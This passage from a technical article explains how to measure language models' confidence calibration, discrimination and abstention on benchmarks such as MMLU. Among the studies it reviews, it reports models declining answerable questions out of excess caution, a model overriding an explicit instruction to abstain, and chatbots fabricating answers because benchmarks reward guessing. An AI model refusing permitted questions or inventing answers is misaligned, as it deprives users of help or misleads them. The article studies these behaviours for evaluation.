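Using fewer bins lowers the noise too. With four bins instead of ten, that 0.107 would fall to about 0.07, but wider bins let more real errors cancel. Kong and colleagues computed ECE with six sets of bins on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions. For the tuned version of Qwen3 8B, which was overconfident throughout, all six gave 0.127. After they recalibrated the model with their own method, its ECE ranged from 0.035 to 0.071 depending on the bins. The test had more than 5,000 questions,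 so chance explains little of this range. The remaining errors probably went in both directions and cancelled in some bins but not in others.

Bias correction estimates how much noise adds to the measured calibration error and subtracts that amount. This is easiest with squared gaps, because in a bin of m questions where the model's true accuracy is p, noise raises the expected squared gap by p(1 − p)/m, which the tester can estimate from the answers in the bin. For a well-calibrated model, the corrected value can be negative, which only means that the measured error was smaller than the error expected from noise.

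Roelofs and colleagues also propose ECE-sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data. The tester sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into two bins, then three, then four, stopping when accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next and using the last number that passed. With few questions, noise soon breaks this pattern, so the method settles on a small number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its calibration measurements on language models.

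ECE-sweep assumes that more confident answers are more often right, so it is less suitable for a model whose confidence doesn't track its accuracy. In the simulations, the debiased estimate did better for perfectly calibrated models and ECE-sweep did better for miscalibrated ones. A tester won't know which kind of model they have before measuring its calibration, so it is reasonable to report both estimates, since neither needs new responses.

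### Resampling the questions

A *bootstrap* estimates how much a score depends on the choice of questions. For a set of 200 questions, the tester draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. The tester does this 1,000 times and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores as a confidence interval. If the model answered each question three times, the tester must include all three responses whenever that question is drawn, or the bootstrap will treat repeated runs as new questions.

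Bootstrap intervals work well for the Brier score, which is a plain average and has no small-sample bias. They work less well for ECE, because resampling adds noise to a sample that is already noisy, and noise raises ECE. A perfectly calibrated model whose ECE averages 0.107 on 100 questions will average about 0.15 across the bootstrap draws. The interval may then be too high, or even exclude the score it is meant to describe, as Kong and colleagues point out for a smoothed version of ECE.

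For ordinary ECE they use a formula instead:

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_m n_m s_m^2}$$

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and s_m² is the variance of outcome minus confidence within the bin. On MMLU this gives 95% margins of 0.006 to 0.007. But the formula doesn't correct the bias either. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 0.009 ± 0.007, which seems to show a small but real calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model could be expected to get about the same score on a test of that size.

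### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, many of the same questions are usually hard for both. If the test happens to include unusually many of these, both scores get worse, but the difference between the scores changes less. A *paired comparison* makes use of this. For each question, the tester subtracts one model's squared error from the other's, then calculates the average difference and its standard error.

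Suppose each model's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.6 when they answer the same questions. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.18, compared with 0.28 if they answer separate questions. The tester would need about 32,000 shared questions, or 80,000 separate questions for each model, for a true difference of 0.002 (such as 0.103 versus 0.105) to equal two standard errors. A difference this small is probably not worth trying to detect, even with shared questions.

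To compare two models question by question, the tester needs both models' results for every question, which benchmark papers often don't publish. If one model declines 20% of the questions, the tester also has to drop those questions for both models or decide how to score the refusals.

### Simulating a calibrated model

The most direct check for a single model is to simulate the ECE it would get if it were perfectly calibrated. The tester keeps the model's real confidences but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that an answer given at 80% confidence has an 80% chance of counting as right. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECEs that chance alone would produce with the same bins, number of questions and spread of confidence as the real test.

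On 100 questions with evenly spread confidence, these simulated ECEs would average 0.107, and about one in twenty would exceed 0.15. A measured ECE of 0.12 would therefore not be evidence of miscalibration. On ConfidenceBench, which has 200 questions and ten bins from 0 to 100%, evenly spread confidence would give an average of 0.067, the same as GPT-5's ECE at standard effort. GPT-5's confidence surely isn't evenly spread, so a proper comparison requires its individual responses.

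Passing this check is weak evidence of good calibration if the test is small. The model that is 5 points overconfident has an expected ECE of 0.118 on 100 questions, so it would usually pass.

Testers can calculate in advance how many questions they need. The signed confidence gap is convenient for this because its noise averages out to zero. The table shows how many questions give an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence, if the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that the model's confidence is evenly spread and that the model is overconfident by the same amount at every confidence level.

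| Overconfidence | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 150 |
| 5 points | about 600 |
| 2 points | about 3,700 |
| 1 point | about 15,000 |

These numbers are a best case, because miscalibration is harder to detect in a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Even in the best case, detecting one percentage point of overconfidence takes slightly more questions than MMLU has. In a subject with 100 questions, a tester can reliably detect overconfidence only of about 12 percentage points or more.

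## Combining subjects of different size and difficulty

Pooling the answers from all 57 MMLU subjects gives a tester enough questions to measure calibration precisely. But a model can be overconfident in one subject and underconfident in another, and these errors can cancel in the pooled result.

Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in every answer on a test with two subjects:

| Subject | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
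|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 100 | 60 | 60% | +20 points |
| History | 400 | 340 | 85% | −5 points |
| Both | 500 | 400 | 80% | 0 |

The *pooled* gap is 0, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. The *question-weighted* gap weights the size of each subject's gap by that subject's share of the questions, which gives 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. The *subject-weighted* gap counts both subjects equally, so it is (0.20 + 0.05)/2 = 0.125.

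The pooled gap is right for someone who will ask questions in the same mix of subjects as the test and only cares about the overall error rate. The question-weighted gap measures how far confidence is from accuracy, on average, in the subject of a question drawn from that mix. The subject-weighted gap is more useful to someone who will use the model in one subject but doesn't yet know which.

The pooled gap is zero only because history has four times as many questions as algebra. If a user asks the same number of questions about each subject, 72.5% of the model's answers will be correct at 80% confidence.

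The same applies to ECE. If the tester uses the same bins throughout, pooled ECE can't exceed the question-weighted average of the subjects' ECEs, because pooling can cancel errors but can't add any.

### Does this happen on MMLU?

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found that LLaMA-65B, a 2023 Meta model, had a lower ECE on MMLU as a whole than in most of its subjects. They also show a model with an ECE of 0.02 on five subjects combined but about 0.07 in virology, the worst of the five.

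Small-sample bias surely explains some of this difference. MMLU averages 186 test questions per subject outside its five largest subjects. With that few questions, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidence would have an ECE of about 0.08. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report the same pattern on XNLI, a language-understanding dataset with larger groups.

Their recalibration experiment is better evidence. They trained a second model to take 20 questions from a mix of subjects, without the answers, and predict how to adjust the first model's confidence for that mix. This cut LLaMA-65B's average ECE from 0.109 to 0.074, while a single temperature for all subjects cut it only to 0.099. For Google's PaLM 2 Large, the ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.053, and a single temperature didn't help. The test mixes came from the same 57 subjects as the training mixes, so the second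 model may have learned some chance errors specific to MMLU, but that probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

### GPT-3's confidence by subject

Chance can't explain the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, 24 points, that Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2020 when they gave GPT-3 no worked examples. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the largest of 57 gaps will be substantial. If the model is right 70% of the time and each subject has 100 questions, the gap in one subject has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points, and the largest gap among the 57 subjects would typically be about 11 or 12 points. GPT-3's accuracy was only 37.7%, which raises these figures slightly, but most MMLU subjects have more than 100 questions, which lowers them. A gap of 24 points is about five standard deviations even in the smallest subjects.

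With five worked examples, the largest gap was 14 points, which is less conclusive. If every subject had 100 questions, a calibrated model as accurate as GPT-3 would show a gap that large in at least one subject on about a quarter of such tests.

Giving GPT-3 examples also raised the correlation between its average confidence and its accuracy across subjects from 0.63 to 0.81. Its accuracy with examples ranged from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy, so a model could separate many right answers from wrong ones just by being less confident about chemistry.

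### Discrimination from hard subjects alone

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in an easy subject and 50% in a hard one, with 100 questions in each. Its confidence is 90% on every easy question and 50% on every hard one. Because its confidence doesn't vary within a subject, the AUROC for each subject is 0.5.

The pooled AUROC compares all 140 right answers with all 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. In 3,400 of them, both answers come from the same subject and tie. In the other 5,000, the answers come from different subjects, and the right answer has the higher confidence 90% of the time. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives the general formula:

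$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

N is the number of pairs of each kind, and A is the AUROC among them. In this example, the formula gives (3,400 × 0.5 + 5,000 × 0.9)/8,400, or about 0.74. This discrimination can't help a student who only asks about the hard subject, even though the overall figure looks decent.

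Pairs from different subjects matter even more when there are many subjects. With 57 subjects of equal size and difficulty, only one pair in 57 comes from a single subject. The paper that gives the formula applies it to groups that each consist of one question answered many times. For one measure of confidence, the AUROC was 0.583 for pairs from the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

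Pooling can also hide good discrimination. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that separates right from wrong answers perfectly within every group, but whose overall level varies between groups in a way unrelated to accuracy. With 57 equal groups, its pooled AUROC would be only 0.51.

They also compared 35 measures of confidence on 11,019 saved answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four datasets, including MMLU. In half of the data, they found 239 pairs of measures in which one did better on every dataset. In 66 of those pairs, the other measure did better on some mix of the datasets. All 66 reversals disappeared when they adjusted each measure to have nearly the same spread of scores on every dataset. The reversals depended heavily on how the answers were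 graded. Of 62 found in the other half of the data, only 13 also occurred in this half under all three grading rules.

Whether a tester should report the pooled AUROC or the average within subjects depends on which answers the user will rank together. A help desk that sends its least confident answers to a person, whatever the topic, needs the pooled figure for its own mix of questions, while a clinic that gets only medical questions needs the figure for medicine. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports pooled AUROC only for completeness, because a method can score well on it by ranking the easiest examples first.

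### Discrimination in recent models

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 MMLU questions, divided equally among six groups of subjects. AUROC averaged 0.750 on applied and professional subjects, 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. Difficulty doesn't explain these differences in any simple way, because accuracy was lowest on the applied subjects.

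The table shows three of the models. The "average" column is the plain average of each model's six group scores.

| Model | Applied | Science | Formal | Average of six groups | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.847 | 0.758 | 0.743 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.889 | 0.485 | 0.573 | 0.657 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.818 | 0.649 | 0.539 | 0.695 | 0.649 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on science questions, but its pooled score does not show this. Cacioli gives a 95% interval of 0.470 to 0.497 for the science AUROC and concludes that the difference from applied subjects is not sampling noise. The interval is probably too narrow, because a bootstrap can only resample the errors a model happened to make. If every wrong science answer had the same top confidence as 97% of the right ones, AUROC would be 0.485 and would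 barely change between resamples, even with only a few errors. Gemini answered only 981 of the 1,500 questions, so it may well have made only a few errors in science.

The 198 combinations of model and group had a median of 20 errors, and 28 of them had fewer than ten. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, the models' pooled scores correlated at 0.87 between halves, but each model's pattern across the six groups correlated at only about 0.16. The averages over 33 models are therefore much more reliable than any one model's pattern.

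### Using one subject's adjustment on another

In the first example, a tester who fits an adjustment on algebra will lower the model's confidence from 80% to 60%. The same adjustment leaves the model 25 points underconfident on history instead of 5.

Confidence thresholds have the same problem. Li and colleagues used the pooled MMLU results to choose a threshold above which PaLM 2 Large should be right at least 90% of the time, but the model met that target in only 64% of their test mixes. Choosing a threshold for each mix raised this to 85%. Most of that improvement seems to come from training the second model to avoid overestimating accuracy, since the figure was 68% without that precaution.

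Adjusting a model's confidence using results from one benchmark can make it less accurate on another. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested Qwen3 8B, which got 83% of MMLU questions right but only 21% on PopQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. They replaced each level of confidence with the accuracy measured at that level. Fitting this adjustment on PopQA and applying it to MMLU worsened the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.439. An adjustment fitted on MMLU-Pro worked almost as well on MMLU as one fitted on MMLU itself (0.142 against 0.137), but more than half of MMLU-Pro's questions come from MMLU.

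### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of options instead of a single answer, and builds the sets to contain the right option at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, applied it to LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects. With 50 fitting questions, it works like this:

1. For each fitting question, subtract the probability the model gave the right option from 1. A high score means the model gave the right option little probability.
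2. Sort the 50 scores and take the 46th lowest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, include every option whose own score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.88, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 12%. For the question about the list 25, 26, ..., 100, the model gave a probability of 80% to the answer 75, 15% to the answer 76, and less than 4% to each of the others. The set is therefore {75, 76}, which contains the right answer, 76, although the model's first choice was wrong.

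The method assumes that the fitting and test questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when a tester shuffles one pool of questions and splits it. The score of the new question's right option is then equally likely to have any rank among the 51 scores, so the probability that it is among the lowest 46 is 46/51, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, but the sets are larger for a poor model.

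The sets reached the 90% target in all 16 subjects when Kumar and colleagues fitted and tested on the same subject. This was almost certain in advance, because they split each subject's questions at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable. The size of the sets is more informative, averaging 2.4 of the four options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic, where the method ruled out hardly any.

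The guarantee can fail when the subjects differ. When a threshold fitted on high school computer science was applied to business ethics, the sets contained the right option only about 83% of the time. However, each of these subjects has only 100 test questions, so the standard error is about 4 points, and with 240 possible pairings, some would fall that low by chance even if all the subjects were exchangeable. Kumar and colleagues found smaller deviations among clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology. This suggests that thresholds transfer better between similar subjects, but these subjects are also larger, so their results are less noisy.

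Fitting on a pool of all subjects doesn't guarantee 90% in each one. In the two-subject test, the sets could contain the right option for 95% of history questions and 70% of algebra questions and still reach 90% overall.

### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* requires a model's confidence to be calibrated within many groups at once. The groups can overlap, so one question might count as both medicine and law. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, measure the error in a group g as

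$$\text{error}(g) = \sum_v P(v \mid g)\,\bigl(v - \text{acc}_{v,g}\bigr)^2$$

where v is a level of confidence, P(v | g) is the share of the group's answers at that level, and acc is their accuracy. They require this error to be below α/P(g), where α is a chosen tolerance and P(g) is the group's share of all questions.

This definition allows larger gaps in smaller groups. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be about 10 points in professional law, which has 11% of MMLU's test questions, but about 37 points in abstract algebra, which has 0.7%. A stricter limit would be hard to check with so few questions.

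The basic algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error, corrects the confidence there, and repeats until every group is within the tolerance. In the two-subject example, it would first lower the confidence to 60% in algebra, then raise it to 85% in history, reducing the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15.

Detommaso and colleagues tested several versions of multicalibration on four open models. Over 16 broad MMLU topics, the squared error averaged 0.091 before any adjustment. Their best multicalibration method reduced it to 0.023, but a simple correction that used the same two fitted numbers for every question did almost as well, at 0.027. The basic algorithm reduced it only to 0.041 because it fitted chance errors in small groups. Their improved version corrects larger sets of answers at a time and stops when the Brier score on separate questions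 no longer improves.

Fedorova and colleagues found a similar pattern in October 2026. They sorted MMLU questions into 39 overlapping topics and also grouped Qwen3 8B's answers by features of its written reasoning. Another model labelled these features by answering ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim. The table gives results on 4,126 held-out questions.

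| Adjustment | Brier score | Average squared error by topic | Worst topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.382 |
| Same for all questions | 0.137 | 0.011 | 0.061 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.010 | 0.030 |

The adjustment that ignored topics removed about 90% of the average topic error. The remaining error may be mostly noise, because the topics average about 160 questions, and at that size even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error between 0.005 and 0.010, depending on how many of the ten confidence bins its answers fall into.

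Grouping by reasoning improved the Brier score more than grouping by topic did, because errors can also cancel within a topic. After the adjustment by topic, the computer security answers with 70–80% confidence looked well calibrated, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% were right when the reasoning listed several options as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These percentages imply groups of about 34 and 53 answers, so the difference is far larger than chance would normally produce, although Fedorova and colleagues picked this example from many.

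The adjustments by reasoning also transferred better to other benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without options, the unadjusted Brier score was 0.294. The adjustment by topic fitted on MMLU reduced it to 0.272, and the adjustment by reasoning reduced it to 0.184. A model whose reasoning switches between two answers is probably less reliable on any subject, whereas MMLU's topics may not fit trivia questions well.

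## Testing whether a model declines when it should

Abstention tests directly check whether a model declines to answer when it should. Most people who use chatbots depend on the model to do this because they see only its answers. A clinic that can also see the model's confidence can set its own threshold and hold back answers that fall below it.

### Five ways to set up the test

| Design | Is the right option listed? | When the model should decline | What declining should show |
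|---|---|---|---|
| Add an "unknown" option | Yes | Not stated | Lack of knowledge |
| Replace an option with "none of the above" | Only if the replaced option was wrong | When the right option is gone | No valid option |
| Remove the right option | No | Always | No valid option |
| Take off points for wrong answers | Yes | When an answer would lose points on average | Lack of knowledge |
| Name a confidence threshold | Yes | When confidence is below the threshold | Lack of knowledge |

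A question might ask how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The answer is 76. If the tester has removed 76 from the options, a model that can count the list should decline because it is sure that the right answer is missing. A model that can't count the list should decline whether or not 76 is an option, because it is unsure of the answer. A model may decline correctly in one of these situations but not the other, so a good result on one test design is weak evidence of how the model would do on the others.

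"None of the above" is itself an answer, so it earns full marks when it is correct, and a model can get those marks by guessing. A separate "abstain" response does not answer the question, so the tester has to decide how to score it.

None of these designs is meant to measure policy refusal, so the tester should count copyright refusals like those in ConfidenceBench separately.

### When an answer is worth the risk

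Suppose a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong answer loses *b* points, and declining earns nothing. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$pa - (1-p)b$$

This is above zero, the score for declining, when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and declining earns none, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. Reducing the penalty to a third of a point lowers the threshold to 25%, so a blind guess among four options scores zero on average. In general, if a right answer earns *a* points, a wrong one loses *b*, and declining earns *c*, the threshold is (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*), so giving points for declining raises it.

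Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so *b* and the threshold are both 0, and the model should answer every question, however unsure it is. For example, a model might know the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and have no idea about the rest. If it declines those 400, it scores 60%. If it guesses, it gets about 100 of them right and scores about 70%, so a leaderboard would rank the guesser higher.

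In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots still make up answers partly because developers want their models to do well on the main benchmarks, which reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an honest "I don't know" may still score below an answer with made-up facts.

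Under right-or-wrong marking, declining to answer is never the best choice for a test-taker who wants the highest expected score. The proof is simple, but it doesn't show how much benchmark scores influence the way companies train their models, since a company could accept a lower score and train its model to decline.

They propose putting the threshold in the instructions of existing benchmarks. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. By the rule above, the break-even confidence is then *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Some exams for people, such as the Indian engineering entrance exam JEE, already deduct points for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

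Stating the threshold also makes comparisons fairer. If the penalty is secret, cautious models do better than bold ones when it happens to be high, and worse when it happens to be low. With a stated threshold, the same model can be bold at 50% and cautious at 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*. A tester can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds, without measuring the model's confidence.

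### Why the refusal rate is not enough

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a model answers. It should be reported with the accuracy on answered questions, because either figure is easy to improve by making the other worse. A model may have perfect accuracy but be useless if it answers only the one question it is surest about.

The two figures combine neatly if a right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t, which again makes *t* the break-even confidence:

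$$\text{average score} = \text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy on answered questions} - t)$$

A model that answers 50% of the questions and gets 80% of those right scores 0.10 at a threshold of 60% and −0.05 at a threshold of 90%, where it would have scored higher by declining every question.

The refusal rate alone doesn't show which questions a model declined. For example, two models might each get 700 of 1,000 questions right when they have to answer all of them, and each decline 300 when they are allowed to. If one declines exactly the 300 it would have got wrong, all its remaining answers are right. If the other declines 300 at random, only about 70% of its remaining answers are right.

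To tell such models apart, the tester needs to know what they would have answered. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked for a best guess after every refusal, then counted how many errors each model avoided and how many right answers it withheld. When told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini declined 88% of the open-ended factual questions it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions under the same instruction, so it avoided nearly every error without showing any ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

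### GPT-4o with permission to abstain

When Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o decline some of their 1,000 factual questions, it gave fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | – | 63.7% |
| Could decline | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |

If GPT-4o would otherwise have given the same answers as before, it avoided 229 errors and withheld 337 correct answers by declining. About 60% of the answers it withheld would have been correct, only slightly below the 63.7% for all questions. These counts are approximate because its original answer remained its top choice among the four real options on only 82% of the questions.

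Under the scoring rule, declining as GPT-4o did scores higher than answering everything only if the threshold is above about 60%, and higher than declining everything only if the threshold is below 69.1%. The penalty for a wrong answer must therefore be between about 1.5 and 2.2 times the reward for a right one. Outside that range, GPT-4o would have scored higher by ignoring its confidence and either answering every question or declining every question.

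Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested whether confidence drives the decision to decline. GPT-4o's confidence in its original answer was the strongest predictor of whether it declined, with a standardised effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. However, confidence left most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained.

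This relationship gives an estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. The estimate depends on the statistical model used, and the published coefficients for a version that uses confidence alone give 56%.

The shift from declining to answering was also very gradual. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o answers half the time at 77% confidence, but it still declines 27% of the time at 97% confidence and answers 27% of the time at 57%. This helps to explain why it was right on only 69.1% of the questions it answered. If its confidence had been calibrated and it had answered only when that confidence was above 77%, it should have been right more than 77% of the time.

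If GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.90, as published, and its confidence scores are bell-shaped, answering only the 43.4% of questions it was most confident about would have given an accuracy of about 94%. But that AUROC may be too high for this purpose. The paper gives both 0.81 and 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model in the same study, perhaps because one figure covers all the options and the other only the chosen answer. If GPT-4o's true AUROC were as low as 0.62, the best possible accuracy would be about 73%, much closer to its actual 69.1%.

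The strongest evidence that something like confidence affects the decision to decline comes from *steering*, adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity. Kumaran and colleagues moved Gemma's refusal rate between 66.5% and 7.0% by adding a pattern associated with low or high confidence. They built the pattern by comparing questions where Gemma strongly favoured an answer over declining with questions where it favoured one only slightly. The pattern may therefore partly represent a general tendency to decline, which would change the refusal rate even if it were unrelated to confidence.

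### What the prompt asked for

The prompt misleadingly warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct answer, told it to decline if no answer was "clearly correct", and said it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o may have declined some questions because of the warning, even when it could have answered correctly. The prompt also gave no penalty or threshold, so the test can't show whether the 56.6% reflects too much caution or a reasonable reading of the instructions.

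Kumaran and colleagues then stated confidence thresholds from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. According to their fitted curve, at a threshold of 46% it declined half the time even when its confidence was 80%. Raising the threshold by 10 points improved its accuracy on answered questions by only about 1.1 points. The prompt may have encouraged this caution because it described declining as seeking advice from an "oracle" model, and there is little reason to answer if expert help carries no penalty.

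That prompt hardly worked on Gemma, which declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. Choosing the prompt this way is reasonable for studying how Gemma declines when it does, but the results can't show how readily Gemma declines in general. The choice of prompt doesn't affect the GPT-4o results or the steering experiment.

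They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because its refusal rate was only 4%. Their finding that confidence predicted abstention in all four models therefore applies only to models that decline often enough to study. Llama's low refusal rate may be the most important result in the paper for a user who wants to know whether a model will admit ignorance.

### Adding an "Unknown" option

Simply adding another option can make a model decline. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions and to four-option questions. The current version covers newer models, including GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

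On the true-or-false questions, these three models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, although every question was answerable. The share of right answers fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had almost the same effect. One model's output described using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues conclude that much of this abstention only looks like uncertainty. When they removed the extra option and repeated the questions that the models had declined, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had declined, the models nearly always replied that the question was impossible to answer, not that they were unable to answer it.

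The experiment shows that an extra option can cause a model to abstain on questions it could have answered. But the fall in accuracy overstates the effect, because it counts every "Unknown" as a wrong answer. The reported averages imply that accuracy on answered questions rose from 79% to about 91%, with coverage of about 65%. And 66% is a poor success rate for a question with two options, since a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest would get about that many right. Declining those questions makes sense if the threshold for answering is 75%, but not if it is 50%.

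The models could also tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones to some extent. They chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on logic questions where it was the correct answer.

Adding an "Unknown" option to four-option questions lowered the share of right answers by only 1.2 points on average, and no model chose it on more than 2.4% of the MMLU questions. The models may have declined too little. GPT-5.4-nano got only about half of the questions right on LogiQA, a set of logic problems from Chinese civil-service exams, yet it declined only 5.6% of them. Declining so rarely is sensible under ordinary scoring, and Ling and colleagues specified no penalty for wrong answers. Without a stated threshold for answering, an "unknown" option partly measures which scoring rule the model follows by default.

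### Removing the right option

The models that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022 probably did worse when "none of the above" was an option because it is harder to judge than an ordinary option. The model has to rule out all the others instead of just finding the most plausible one. Current models are much stronger, but they still have this difficulty.

In October 2026, Kim and Jung tested whether models decline to answer when no option is right. They removed the right option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. They had started with 1,237 questions and dropped 47 whose answer key seemed wrong and 72 that might have a second right option. One of the 72 asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots and listed both 1:04 and 15:60 as options.

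The models worked through each question in writing and could then pick a remaining option or reply "ABSTAIN". Under the prompt's scoring rule, a right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 point and abstaining scored 0. The prompt also included an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The last column of the table covers only questions the model had answered correctly all three times when the right option was included.

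| Model | Accuracy with right option | Declined without it | Declined, questions solved three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 54.5% |

GPT-5 could solve almost all of these problems, but it picked a wrong option on about one in ten of those it had solved every time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on about one in five. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of these errors. High accuracy on a normal test doesn't guarantee that a model will notice that the correct answer is missing, or act on it.

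It is less clear that answering was irrational. With 4 points for a right answer and 1 point off for a wrong one, the threshold for answering is a 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, chance of being right. Kim and Jung call abstaining the best choice under this scoring, which is true for someone who knows that the right option was removed. The model doesn't have that information, and when the answer it worked out isn't on the list, another possible explanation is that the question contains a mistake.

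In one example, GPT-5 mini was asked for the smallest group size that guarantees either three people who all know each other or two who don't know each other (the original question uses graphs). It correctly worked out the answer, 3, and noted that 3 was not among the choices. It then cited a well-known problem whose answer, 6, was listed, and concluded that 6 must be the intended answer. If 6 had a 30% chance of being right, choosing it would score 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. Misprints and wrong answer keys are also common enough to take seriously, since Kim and Jung dropped nearly 4% of the original questions for apparent errors in the key.

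This defence doesn't cover every case. On another question, GPT-5 mini calculated a sum as 1.58198 and chose 1.618 only because it was the closest option. The prompt had told it to abstain if no choice was correct, so it broke an explicit instruction, regardless of the scoring. Kim and Jung did not ask the models how confident they were in their choices, so we can't tell how many of the wrong ones were reasonable guesses.

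### Do models respond to the penalty?

Kim and Jung also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2 points on six models, not including GPT-5. The size of the penalty made little difference. GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option on 13.1% of the questions it had solved three times when the penalty was 0.5, 12.8% when it was 1, and 13.2% when it was 2. No model's rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points.

This is weak evidence that models ignore penalties, because the confidence threshold for answering rose only from 11% to 20% to 33%. A model should abstain at all three penalties if it gives every option almost no chance of being right, and answer at all three if it gives one option a 50% chance. Only answers with a confidence between 11% and 33% should change, and there may have been few of those. A penalty of 36 points would have raised the threshold to 90% and given a much clearer test.

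The wording of the instructions mattered more. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 9.1% of the questions it had solved when the prompt told it to abstain if no choice was correct. The rate was 31.2% when the prompt only explained the scoring, and 32.5% when it told the model to abstain if unsure. The last instruction doesn't really fit, since a model that has solved the problem is not unsure of the answer. But people who give a chatbot a faulty list of options will rarely warn it that every option might be wrong, so the higher rates may be closer to what happens in practice.

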